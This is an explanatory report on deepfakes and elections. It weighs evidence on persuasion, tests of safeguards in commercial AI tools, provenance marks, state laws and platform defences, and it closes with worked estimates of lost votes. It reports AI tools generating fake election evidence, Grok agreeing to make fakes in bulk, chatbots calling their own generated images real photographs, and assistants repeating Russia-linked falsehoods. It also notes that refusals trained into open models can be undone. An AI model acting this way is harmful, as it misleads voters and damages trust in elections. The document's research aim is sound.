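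Party loyalty also affects which real videos people doubt. Barari and colleagues included a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats thought it was real, according to Washington University in St. Louis. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The researchers had asked everyone to look for fakes, which gave people an acceptable reason to reject clips they disliked. Similarly, in 2024, people claimed that real photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI-generated, although the Atlantic Council notes that thousands of people had been there.

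It is still unclear whether these doubts have weakened people's general trust in what they see. *Don't Panic (Yet)* mentions a small German experiment in which deepfakes made participants find all kinds of media less credible, even after they learned that the clips were fake. But Simon and Altay find little evidence of widespread doubt so far. They expect people to rely more on sources they already trust, and think AI adds little, if anything, to the excuses politicians have always had.

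Some philosophers are hopeful about growing doubt, because deepfakes may stop working once everyone expects them, just as harmless snakes that imitate the stripes of venomous ones fool predators only while they are rare. Cavedon-Taylor replies that the loss would outweigh the gain. Most people know their leaders only through recordings, so an electorate that ignored all recordings would be safe from deepfakes but would find it much harder to hold leaders to their promises.

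### Is persuasion too hard for fakes to matter?

Simon and Altay argue against alarm on the grounds that even a convincing deepfake has to overcome several obstacles before it can affect a vote, and that better technology helps with few of them. The fake has to reach people who are already overwhelmed with messages and interest those who did not already want to hear it, although the audience for false stories is mostly a small group that looks for them. It also has to compete with party loyalty, personal experience and sources that voters have trusted for years.

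They argue that quality does little to overcome these obstacles, because people judge a video largely by its source. A shaky phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger. They add that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote, so the lies themselves probably changed few votes.

This argument is strong for national campaigns, and all the field evidence above supports it. It is weaker where an election is very close, where voters have no time to check whether a fake is real, or where the fake isn't meant to change anyone's opinion.

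In a close election, an effect too small for most experiments to detect can decide the result. Suppose a fake reduces a candidate's lead by 1,000 votes in a state where a million people vote, which is 0.1 percentage points. If the result without the fake was equally likely to be anything from a ten-point defeat to a ten-point win, the chance that the fake turns a win into a defeat is 0.1/20, or 0.5%. Across 50 such elections, the chance of at least one changed result is about 22%. That risk is not negligible, but an ordinary advertisement that reduced the lead by the same amount would carry the same risk. Small effects therefore matter when margins are close, but close margins aren't evidence that AI produces larger effects.

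Timing is a better reason to worry about fakes in particular. The damage to Pelosi's reputation mostly faded within about a week, so the effect of a fake released in September might fade before the election, but one released the night before the vote, as the Macri video was, could still affect voters' opinions when they vote. Field experiments on long campaigns don't really test this case, because rivals and reporters have time to respond. But most people have chosen a candidate by the last day, and some have already voted. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, points out that a fake needs both good timing and the attention of a fragmented online audience. A fake released late has less time to reach that audience.

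Simon and Altay's argument hardly applies to false voting instructions. Someone wrongly told that the election is on Wednesday can miss it without liking their candidate any less, and a committed supporter may be particularly keen to follow the new instructions. Simon and Altay themselves note that people readily accept plain facts from sources they trust, such as the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death, and an election date is that kind of fact. They also say that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy, but a caller using the county clerk's cloned voice can exploit the trust people already have in the clerk.

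Most experiments have tested fake scandals, speeches and political claims, so they provide little evidence of how many people would act on a fake call meant to keep them from voting. Testing this on real voters would be hard without depriving some of them of a vote. It is also unclear how much AI adds, since few people know what their county clerk sounds like, and a stranger claiming to be the clerk might be just as effective. Cloning a familiar voice, such as a president's or a popular local mayor's, has a clearer advantage, particularly if the finding by Groh and colleagues about voice actors holds for phone calls.

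Cavedon-Taylor agrees that deepfakes have had little effect on elections so far, but argues that the reason leaves democracies in a catch-22. Politics in many democracies is so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters already doubt most of what they hear, and few bother to act on one more dubious item. If reforms made politicians more honest, voters would start to take political information seriously again, and a convincing fake could then do far more harm. Leaving politics as it is would avoid that risk, but voters would have to go on living with the lies.

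Cavedon-Taylor presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and as one reason against reform that other reasons may outweigh. Cavedon-Taylor doubts that people would believe honest politicians who exposed fakes, because even voters who trusted a politician would be right to want an investigation before accepting a denial. But an honest political system would presumably also have trusted broadcasters and election offices that could correct a false report of a candidate's withdrawal or a false polling date within minutes. Corrections don't travel as far as lies on social media, as Cavedon-Taylor points out, so much would depend on whether people turned to those institutions before they voted.

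Distrust may also not be what has prevented harm so far. It did not stop the Warren deepfake from fooling 42% of its viewers in 2020, in a country where politics was already bitterly divided. Perhaps many people believe fakes but vote for their party anyway. If so, party loyalty protects elections more than cynicism does, and that protection would remain if politicians became more honest. A local election without party labels might lack both protections, especially if people know the officials and generally believe them.

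## Which defences change what an actor can do

If a company blocks its voice cloner from imitating politicians, the effect depends on what blocked users do next. A national party can pay an impersonator, but an aggrieved resident who knows no impersonator, and would be afraid to ask one, may give up. Each defence should therefore be judged by which actors it hinders and whether they can easily overcome the added difficulty.

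### Safeguards in commercial tools

The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. The tests covered six chatbots, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and put false claims to the chatbots, for example about rigged voting machines. All six rejected every claim, even under repeated questioning, though half of the replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

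The results for images, video and audio were much worse. Ahmed reports that every tool produced convincing false material. One image showed someone pushing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box. Others showed an official-looking memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. The Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most of the chatbots refused to help with fakes in bulk, but Grok agreed to.

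In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated the test on six image generators and found real improvement only at OpenAI (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the earlier tests, but now it answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed a gap between the safeguards in its faster and slower versions. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake draft executive order restricting postal voting, which it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. The other generators had changed little.

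A cartoon is a better safeguard than a label because nobody will mistake it for evidence. But one company's improvement achieves little if its rivals stay the same. If six tools each independently refuse 90% of deceptive requests, a user has a 10% chance of success with one tool and a 47% chance after trying all six. If one of the six never refuses, anyone who tries them all will succeed. OpenAI's change probably stops mainly people who act on impulse.

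The Brennan Center's tests also focused on fake evidence of a rigged election, which is easy to make without AI. The people behind the Bucks County video needed only some printed ballots. Safeguards should matter more for deepfakes, which have to imitate a particular person's face or voice.

For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent the same 400 requests for pictures of leading politicians to three image services every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 15%, and StarryAI, which used a modified open model, blocked none. The 17% understates OpenAI's protection, because its software also rewrote the requests it accepted. Only 1% of the rewritten requests still named a politician, so most users would have got a picture of a stranger. Stability AI blocked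 almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when it began to block 96% of requests for pictures of people on the presidential tickets. It relaxed this restriction two weeks after the vote.

Companies can evidently make such deepfakes much harder to get when they want to. But Greene and colleagues based their requests on news headlines, including one about a rally in Wisconsin, so a block could stop a harmless illustration as easily as a smear.

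### Open models and in-house tools

Commercial safeguards work because the company runs the model on its own computers, where it can check each request, inspect the result and ban the customer. Someone who runs an open model privately avoids all three and can undo any refusals the developer trained into it. A state can also have its own engineers build or adapt a tool. By Musser's figure of $600 for adapting a language model, a state refused by a commercial service would need to spend very little on a replacement, though the replacement might be worse.

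States don't always use open models. The Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and legitimate outlets had published some of them. Because the operators used a commercial service, OpenAI had a record of their work. If stricter refusals pushed such groups onto open models, the groups would lose very little but investigators would lose that record, so monitoring is probably more useful than refusal against a state.

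Safeguards in the main commercial products hinder newcomers more than capable actors, but only while the alternatives are worse or harder to find. Installing an open model takes some skill, but services such as StarryAI have already done this for their customers, and anyone can download a voice cloner that needs three seconds of speech.

### Labels, provenance and detection

A company that doesn't prevent a fake can still make it easier to recognise. The simplest way is a visible label, which anyone can read but someone can edit out. Provenance data is a record attached to the file of which tool made it and sometimes how people have edited it since. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the record carries a digital signature that lets software detect alterations to the record. But the record can disappear when a platform compresses the file or a user takes a screenshot. To add an invisible watermark,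 the generator slightly changes the picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can detect. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it often survives copying.

All of these methods work only if whoever runs the generator cooperates. Detection software doesn't need that cooperation because it looks for the traces that generators leave, but it is much less reliable on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets.

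Many people will ask a chatbot whether something is authentic. When the Brennan Center's researchers did this with their own fakes, the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising them, Norden told Hendrix. Some chatbots described their own generated images as real photographs and credited them to real people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok mistook an AI image of burning ambulances for a scene from a real arson attack in London.

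California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to include provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. However, each company may use marks that other companies' tools can't read, so ChatGPT may not recognise a mark from Gemini. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in tests after that date that most chatbots didn't look for the labels, and that only Gemini checked them and did better as a result. Gemini also answered more cautiously, telling users that the data alone couldn't settle whether an image was real.

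Marking AI-generated clips can make the unmarked fakes more believable. If 900 of 1,000 political clips are genuine and none are marked, a clip has a 90% chance of being genuine. If 80 of the 100 fakes come from tools that mark their output, 900 of the 920 unmarked clips are genuine, or 98%. Voters who learn to check for marks will then trust the 20 unmarked fakes more, and many of those will come from capable actors who deliberately avoided the commercial tools. Marking may therefore slightly help a state, even though it hinders careless newcomers.

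Marking genuine material doesn't have this drawback. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) includes a call for campaigns to watermark their authentic press releases. A reporter could then check a supposed withdrawal for the campaign's mark, no matter who made the video. Watermarks would not help with secret recordings, because no campaign will vouch for one that embarrasses it. A politician could point to the missing mark as a reason to doubt a genuine recording, which would increase the liar's dividend.

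### Laws on election deepfakes

By June 2026 more than 30 American states had laws on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

| Type of law | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (the most common) | Requires a clear label on ads that contain deepfakes | New Mexico, Mississippi |
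| Prohibition | Bans realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters | Maryland, Texas |
| Right to one's likeness | Lets people sue over AI imitations made without their permission | Montana, Virginia |

In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the ad's sponsor to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison. No federal law or rule specifically covers AI in political ads, so a candidate's protection depends on state law.

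Courts have limited what states can do about political deepfakes. California passed three laws on them in 2024. According to Tech Brew (2024), one required more disclosure in ads, another made platforms label or block political deepfakes around elections, and the third restricted the people who make and distribute them. Courts have since overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws did not exempt satire and so violated the First Amendment. A satire exemption helps a law survive in court, but it also gives the maker of a deceptive clip an obvious defence. Milei, for instance, said the fake Macri video was a joke.

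Whether a law deters someone depends on the chance of being identified, the chance of losing in court and the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is $20,000. A campaign that has put its name on an ad is certain to be identified, so if it has a 25% chance of losing, its expected penalty is $5,000. That is a lot compared with the $300 cost of a fake but very little compared with $1 million of airtime. A resident with a 20% chance of being traced, and a 50% chance of losing if traced, faces an expected penalty of $2,000, enough to put off most people with a grudge. For a covert foreign group, the expected penalty is close to zero because a state court could hardly collect the money even if somebody identified the group.

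Texas's ban on deceptive deepfakes shows both limits. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began there, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Texas courts have little power over whoever made it. The ban also didn't stop Paxton's campaign from releasing its own deepfake of Talarico, and the campaign's lawyers could at least dispute that the campaign intended to deceive anyone. Disclosure rules have gaps too. Only 27% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October disclosed their use of AI, although some of the others may have run where no rule applied.

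Phone calls are the main area where federal rules apply. In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call, the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by AI. The ruling closed a possible loophole, but it matters more for AI callers that hold live conversations, because a message like the Biden call is prerecorded whether a person or a computer speaks it. Kramer's fine was for the false caller ID and didn't depend on the ruling.

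Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The American Prospect that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems" because the technology moves so fast. That is a good argument against laws that name particular tools. A law against lying to voters about the date of an election would not become obsolete as the tools change, and it would apply equally to a human impersonator.

### Fake accounts and platforms

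Covert operations often depend on fake accounts, which platforms can make more expensive by removing them sooner. If an operation runs 1,000 accounts that cost $5 each and last 50 days, replacing them costs $100 a day. If the platform removes them after five days, that rises to $1,000 a day. A state can afford this, but its new accounts start without followers, and rebuilding an audience takes much longer than buying an account. A newcomer who posts in their town's Facebook group under their own name has no fake accounts to lose. Removing fake accounts is therefore one of the few defences that hinder a foreign state more than a newcomer.

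Acting against a small number of accounts may be enough to make a difference. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* cites research on Twitter in 2016, when 0.1% of users did 80% of the sharing of fake news. But the data are ten years old, and some of the most active sharers may be real people with sincere views. A former justice minister shared the Slovak recording, for example, and a platform couldn't remove that account as fake.

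Governments sometimes seize the websites an operation uses. In September 2024 the Justice Department said it had seized dozens of domains belonging to a Russian campaign. Seizures interrupt an operation, but new domains are cheap. The people behind DCWeekly quickly set up similar sites after the BBC exposed it.

Platforms have been moving some of this work from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue review of six platforms described by EconoTimes. Outside researchers have little or no access to the automated systems, so they can't tell how well these work. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. Arvind Narayanan told Government Technology that the same feature on X was "a big step forward".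 Notes work on cheap fakes as well as deepfakes, but users have to write and rate them first, and a fake released the night before an election leaves little time for that.

### Correcting a fake in time

A correction reduces what the maker of a fake gets for the money, though the fake costs the same to produce. Kramer said anyone could repeat the New Hampshire operation for $500. If such a call would keep 100 people at home, each lost vote costs $5. If a quick correction reaches and convinces 80 of them, the cost rises to $25 per lost vote. The result is the same whether a party or a resident is behind the call, and whether the voice is cloned or an impersonator's.

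Election officials are best placed to correct false voting instructions, because they decide where people vote and can say so with authority. They can do less about an invented scandal. When someone fabricates evidence of a rigged count, officials can point to paper records of the votes, which now exist almost everywhere in the United States except Louisiana. These records may not convince people who already distrust election officials.

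Election officials have lost much of the federal help they once had. After Russia's interference in 2016, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave them training and free services, and an information-sharing centre passed warnings between election offices, companies and national security agencies. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the government had dismantled much of this system over the previous year and a half and withdrawn its support for information sharing. Some states have tried to fill the gap. Many officials would not accept federal help even if the money came back, because they no longer trust the government and the people they used to work with have gone. Around 30% of election officials also report threats, harassment or abuse, and the extra security work leaves their offices with less time. One benefit is that more officials now plan ahead with the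 police and emergency services.

Shared warnings are most useful against an actor who repeats a trick. If someone sends the same fake call to 20 counties one after another and the first county reports it within an hour, the other 19 can prepare. If a resident targets one county once, there is no earlier victim to warn it, so the county office depends on its own readiness. The cuts therefore weaken defences mainly against organised operations. Small offices may have lost training as well as warnings, because they are the least able to pay for the training that CISA used to provide free.

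AI companies could help, but their contact with election officials is poor. In 2024 many of them signed an accord in Munich promising to protect elections from AI, but Norden could no longer find the website that held it. Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that some of the leading developers had set up "war rooms" by election day in 2026. But Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst whose research Bode and Groome describe, still found a sizeable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials.

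Voters who receive a suspicious call can also check it with a chatbot. Bode and Groome cite an audit in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were about 92 to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. That would correct most false calls, but only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The county office is also a safer source. Chatbots can make matters worse when the claims are about candidates. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video about Talarico, which gave its makers free distribution.

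### Restricting tools or acting on distribution and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay for addressing the demand for political falsehoods instead of restricting AI tools. If voters want a false story, old footage or a hired impersonator can supply it, so restricting AI would change how people make fakes more than how many voters believe the story. Measures aimed at distribution also cover cheap fakes such as the Gandhi clip, which restrictions on AI would miss. Restrictions on tools also affect honest users. A voice cloner that refused all politicians would have been useless to the Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis.

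This argument is convincing for national campaigns, where capable actors run most of the operations and have plenty of other tools they can use. But demand changes slowly, and an election office can do little about it before the next vote. False voting instructions don't depend on demand, because nobody wants to be told the wrong date. A platform also can't do much about a call to 300 homes. For a newcomer planning such a call, the voice-cloning tool may be the only part of the plan that someone else controls.

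Even a small obstacle can put off casual users, as ElevenLabs' fee of $1 a month seems to have done in India. The case for restricting tools is therefore strongest for cloning real people's voices and weakest for pictures of ballots, which anyone with a printer can fake. A company can stop its software from imitating a list of presidents and senators, but the list can't cover every county clerk. Requiring proof of the speaker's consent would protect clerks too, and would still have let the candidate with laryngitis use the service.

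## A worked estimate for three kinds of actor

The value of a defence depends on how many votes the fakes would otherwise cost. A rough estimate needs three numbers for each actor:

expected harm = N × p × h

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt reaches its audience and convinces it, and h is the number of votes changed or lost when one succeeds. Marginal risk is this product with cheap tools minus the product without them, added up over all the actors. (The earlier formula's average harm per fake, h₀ or h₁, corresponds to p × h here, except that it counted misled voters instead of votes.)

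Researchers have measured very few of these inputs, so the tables below label each as measured or assumed and give it a low, middle and high value.

### Votes per success

The nearest thing to a measurement of false voting instructions comes from Canada's 2011 federal election, long before cheap voice cloning. Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, studied automated calls that allegedly sent opposition supporters to the wrong polling station or harassed them in a candidate's name. According to a television report they cite, voters first got a call asking whether they would support the Conservatives. Those who said no then got a second call, supposedly from the national election agency, saying their polling station had changed.

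Turnout was slightly higher in the districts with complaints (53.3%, against 52.1% elsewhere), probably because their races were closer, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Cornwall and Kessler instead compared polling stations within each district. Between 2008 and 2011, turnout fell at stations with many opposition voters relative to those with many Conservatives, and this relative drop was larger in the 27 districts on an early list of complaints. They estimated that turnout in those districts was three percentage points lower as a result, or about 2,500 voters per district, with a lower bound of 1,000. But the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they used longer lists from later in the scandal. They had reasons to trust the early list more, but the evidence is still fairly weak because the result depends on which list is used.

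In a poll, 4% of Canadians, or about a million people, strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about their polling station. If all of them lived in the 27 districts, the calls kept about 7% of recipients at home. If some lived elsewhere, the share must have been higher. That seems high, because experiments with ordinary automated calls urging people to vote have found no significant effect on turnout. But a wrong address can stop someone who intends to vote. Cornwall and Kessler also cite a mock election on a university campus in which false information about the date halved turnout, and a warning beforehand removed the effect. Here 7% is the high value, and 1% and 0.1% are assumed middle and low values.

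Such percentages amount to few votes in the case of the New Hampshire call. The FCC counted 9,581 calls started. If someone listened to every one, an effect of 0.1% would mean about 10 lost votes, 1% would mean 96, and 7% would mean 671. Biden won the primary by around 55,000 votes. Even if the company had made all 25,000 calls Kramer first asked for, and 7% of recipients had stayed home, the loss would have been 1,750 votes, or about 3% of the margin.

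The closest district in the Canadian election had a margin of nine votes. A call the size of Kramer's could have reversed a result like that by deterring about one listener in 1,000 from voting, provided everyone deterred supported the winner.

Persuasion is harder to estimate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed people a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Five weeks later, support for the policy was still about five percentage points higher than in a control group. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of this effect would survive in an unskippable YouTube advertisement, which people watch with much less attention. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, so the effect on each viewer could be from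 0.05 to 3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues used the smallest value, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter at $50 per thousand showings. Using the largest value from the same experiment and the lowest price in Google's data ($2.70 per thousand), the estimated cost would be nine cents per persuaded voter.

The field experiments support the low end. The 754 anti-Trump ads per person in 2020 changed turnout by less than half a percentage point. If each ad had an effect of 0.05 points, their combined effect would have been nearly 38 points. Changing a vote is also presumably harder than changing an opinion about college fees. The estimates below therefore use 0.05 points as the middle value, the median expert's 0.7 as the high value, and an assumed 0.01 as the low value.

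### A state operation

Operation Overload's output can serve as a count of attempts. It rose from about 19 items a month to 65, so a three-month campaign would produce about 57 items at the earlier rate and 195 at the later one. The earlier rate only approximates output without cheap tools, and AI may explain only part of the rise.

There is no comparable figure for p. If a success means that a million real voters see a fake and find it credible, each success changes 100, 500 or 7,000 votes at the effects per viewer given above.

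| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes without cheap tools | Measured | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Extra fakes because of AI | Rise measured, AI's share assumed | 35 | 69 | 138 |
| Chance that an original fake succeeds | Assumed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that an extra fake succeeds | Assumed | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Votes changed per success | Assumed | 100 | 500 | 7,000 |
| **Harm without cheap tools (votes)** | | 57 | 570 | 19,950 |
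| **Added harm (votes)** | | 0 | 173 | 48,300 |

In the middle column, output more than doubles but harm rises by only 30%, because an extra fake is a quarter as likely to succeed as an original one. Most people who would see the extra fakes already follow the accounts that posted the originals. The added harm is zero if the audience doesn't grow, since the extra fakes then only compete with the originals, and 690 votes if the extra fakes do as well as the originals.

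Even someone willing to pay has trouble getting an audience. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. It reached 8,253 users, and only 73 of them sent the chatbot two or more messages. In the survey experiments, where participants had no choice about engaging, similar chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads.

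### A funded national campaign

A campaign can buy its audience, so the relevant comparison for an AI ad is the ordinary attack ad that would have run in the same slot. PolitiFact found that one group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days. If a national campaign ran six ads and showed each to a different seven million people, the ads would reach 42 million people in total. Chen and colleagues report that YouTube's own estimate for a month of advertising is also 42 million.

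At 0.05 points per viewer, an ad that works changes 3,500 votes. Chen and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it had done well in earlier research, so the table treats its effect as that of a good ad and assumes that only half of ordinary ads are good. It also assumes that the campaign uses any savings on production to reach more viewers.

| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
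| Ads | Middle value measured for one group | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Chance that an ordinary ad works | Assumed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an AI ad works | Assumed | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Votes changed by an ordinary ad that works | Assumed | 700 | 3,500 | 49,000 |
| Extra audience from production savings | Assumed | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| **Harm without cheap tools (votes)** | | 1,050 | 10,500 | 294,000 |
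| **Added harm (votes)** | | −210 | 315 | 94,080 |

The low result is negative because viewers may resent a deepfake and think worse of the campaign behind it. The middle result would be too small to detect in any national election. The 2026 midterm results would have looked the same if AI ads had moved a few hundred votes in either direction, so they can't confirm Javaid's headline that the ads "didn't sway voters".

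A serious objection to this count is that the 10,500 baseline votes are harm only if the ordinary ads were deceptive too. If the campaign would otherwise have run honest ads, deception would have changed no votes without AI and 10,815 with it. Cheap tools would then have added 10,815 votes changed by election fraud in the broad sense, although the total number of votes changed rose by only 315. Someone who objects to the lying itself would use the larger figure, and someone who cares only about who wins would use the smaller. The two figures are close for campaigns that already used misleading edits or staged scenes.

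### A lone person in a local race

A resident who acts alone makes one attempt or none, so N makes more sense counted across many elections. Suppose that before voice cloning, one person across 1,000 local races would have made a false call about voting, perhaps in their own voice, and that each call reaches 1,000 people. The call succeeds if people hear and believe it before the county office can correct it.

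| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without cheap tools | Assumed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts with cheap tools | Assumed | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of success | Assumed | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Votes lost per success | Assumed | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| **Harm without cheap tools (votes)** | | 0.1 | 3 | 42 |
| **Added harm (votes)** | | 0 | 12 | 2,058 |

None of these inputs was measured. The votes lost per success are the 0.1%, 1% and 7% from above, and only the 7% has any connection with real voters. The table also assumes that a cloned voice works no better than a stranger's. If the clerk is well known locally and the clone makes success twice as likely, the middle result rises from 12 to 27 votes.

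The baseline may be too low, because false calls were possible long before AI. According to Cornwall and Kessler, on election night in 2010, while the polls were still open, an automated call told about 15,000 registered Democrats in Maryland that the only thing left to do was watch TV. A firm with links to the Republican candidate for governor had apparently paid for it. But that was a capable actor in a statewide race, and we can learn little from such cases about how many private individuals wanted to do the same and couldn't.

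### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Actor and middle result | Input that changes | Added harm at low value | Added harm at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, 173 votes | Success of extra fakes relative to originals (none or equal) | 0 | 690 |
| | Extra fakes because of AI | 88 | 345 |
| | Chance that an original fake succeeds | 86 | 431 |
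| | Votes changed per success | 35 | 2,415 |
| Campaign, 315 votes | Chance that an AI ad works | −1,848 | 2,478 |
| | Extra audience from savings | 0 | 1,050 |
| | Number of ads | 158 | 630 |
| | Votes changed by an ad that works | 63 | 4,410 |
| Lone person, 12 votes | Attempts with cheap tools | 0 | 147 |
| | Chance of success | 4 | 24 |
| | Votes lost per success | 1 | 84 |

For the state and the campaign, the number of votes changed per success has the widest range of any input. But it scales harm equally with and without cheap tools, so it doesn't affect the percentage increase the tools cause. In the state's case, harm rises by 30% whether a success changes 100 votes or 7,000. Whether harm rises at all depends on whether extra output gains extra audience. If it gains none, harm doesn't change, and if the new fakes draw as large an audience as the old ones, harm more than doubles. An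 analyst with a limited budget should therefore count real readers before and after the operators adopted AI, instead of running another persuasion experiment.

The estimate for the campaign depends on whether a deepfake works better or worse than the ad it replaces. The Warren experiment found no significant difference between the two. If that holds, the campaign only saves on production, and those savings are small because nearly all the money goes to airtime.

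For the lone person, the number of new attempts matters most. It is also the input we know least about, because nobody has surveyed local election offices.

With one state operation, one campaign and 1,000 local races, the middle values add up to about 500 votes, less than 1% of Biden's margin in New Hampshire. The high values add up to about 144,000 votes, but only if all inputs are that high together. If each of the state operation's four uncertain inputs had an independent one-in-ten chance of being that high, there would be a one-in-10,000 chance that all four were. But the inputs may not be independent, since a better generator could increase both the number of fakes and the share that succeed.

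The combined total also doesn't show where the votes are lost. The state's 173 votes are spread across the country and would almost never change a result. The lone callers' 12 votes come from one or two successful calls that each remove about 10 votes in one place, just enough to reverse a margin of nine. Such margins are rare. The average margin in the Canadian election was 11,195 votes, so even the estimated loss of 2,500 would not have changed the winner in a typical district. Cornwall and Kessler warn that their estimate describes an average district that doesn't exist, and that nobody should use it to question a particular result.

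### Harm that the formula leaves out

Fakes can damage trust without changing which candidate anyone prefers. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything, which would make it hard to vote based on facts. If such doubts kept one in 10,000 voters home in an electorate of 100 million, 10,000 votes would be lost, about 20 times the middle total. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could just as easily be zero.

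Officials lose time even to attempts that fail, so the time lost depends on N and hardly at all on p. The Canadian election agency confirmed receiving over 30,000 reports about the calls. At an assumed ten minutes each, dealing with them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Many of the reports came only after the press covered the investigation, so publicity accounted for part of the burden. A county clerk with two assistants has far less capacity, and a single cloned call on the Monday before an election could take up the office's whole day, even if every voter who rang to check went on to vote.

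### Four errors to check for

- **Airtime counted as production.** The sign is a large sum for "AI ads" with no separate figure for making them. Rogelberg calls AI in political ads a "nine-figure budget line", although nearly all of that money paid for airtime.
- **Output counted as reach.** The sign is a number of posts, articles or calls with no number of people. The 9,581 calls in New Hampshire, for example, are only the calls started.
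- **A baseline that moves with each release.** The sign is a series of reassuring assessments that each compare a new tool with the latest rival. Chen and colleagues make a sounder comparison by setting chatbots against ordinary campaign ads, and they expect to have to repeat it as new models come out.
- **An average that hides a rare decisive case.** The sign is a tiny figure per election with no information about margins. Twelve votes over 1,000 races is 0.012 votes per race, which looks like nothing, but one of those races may have been decided by nine.
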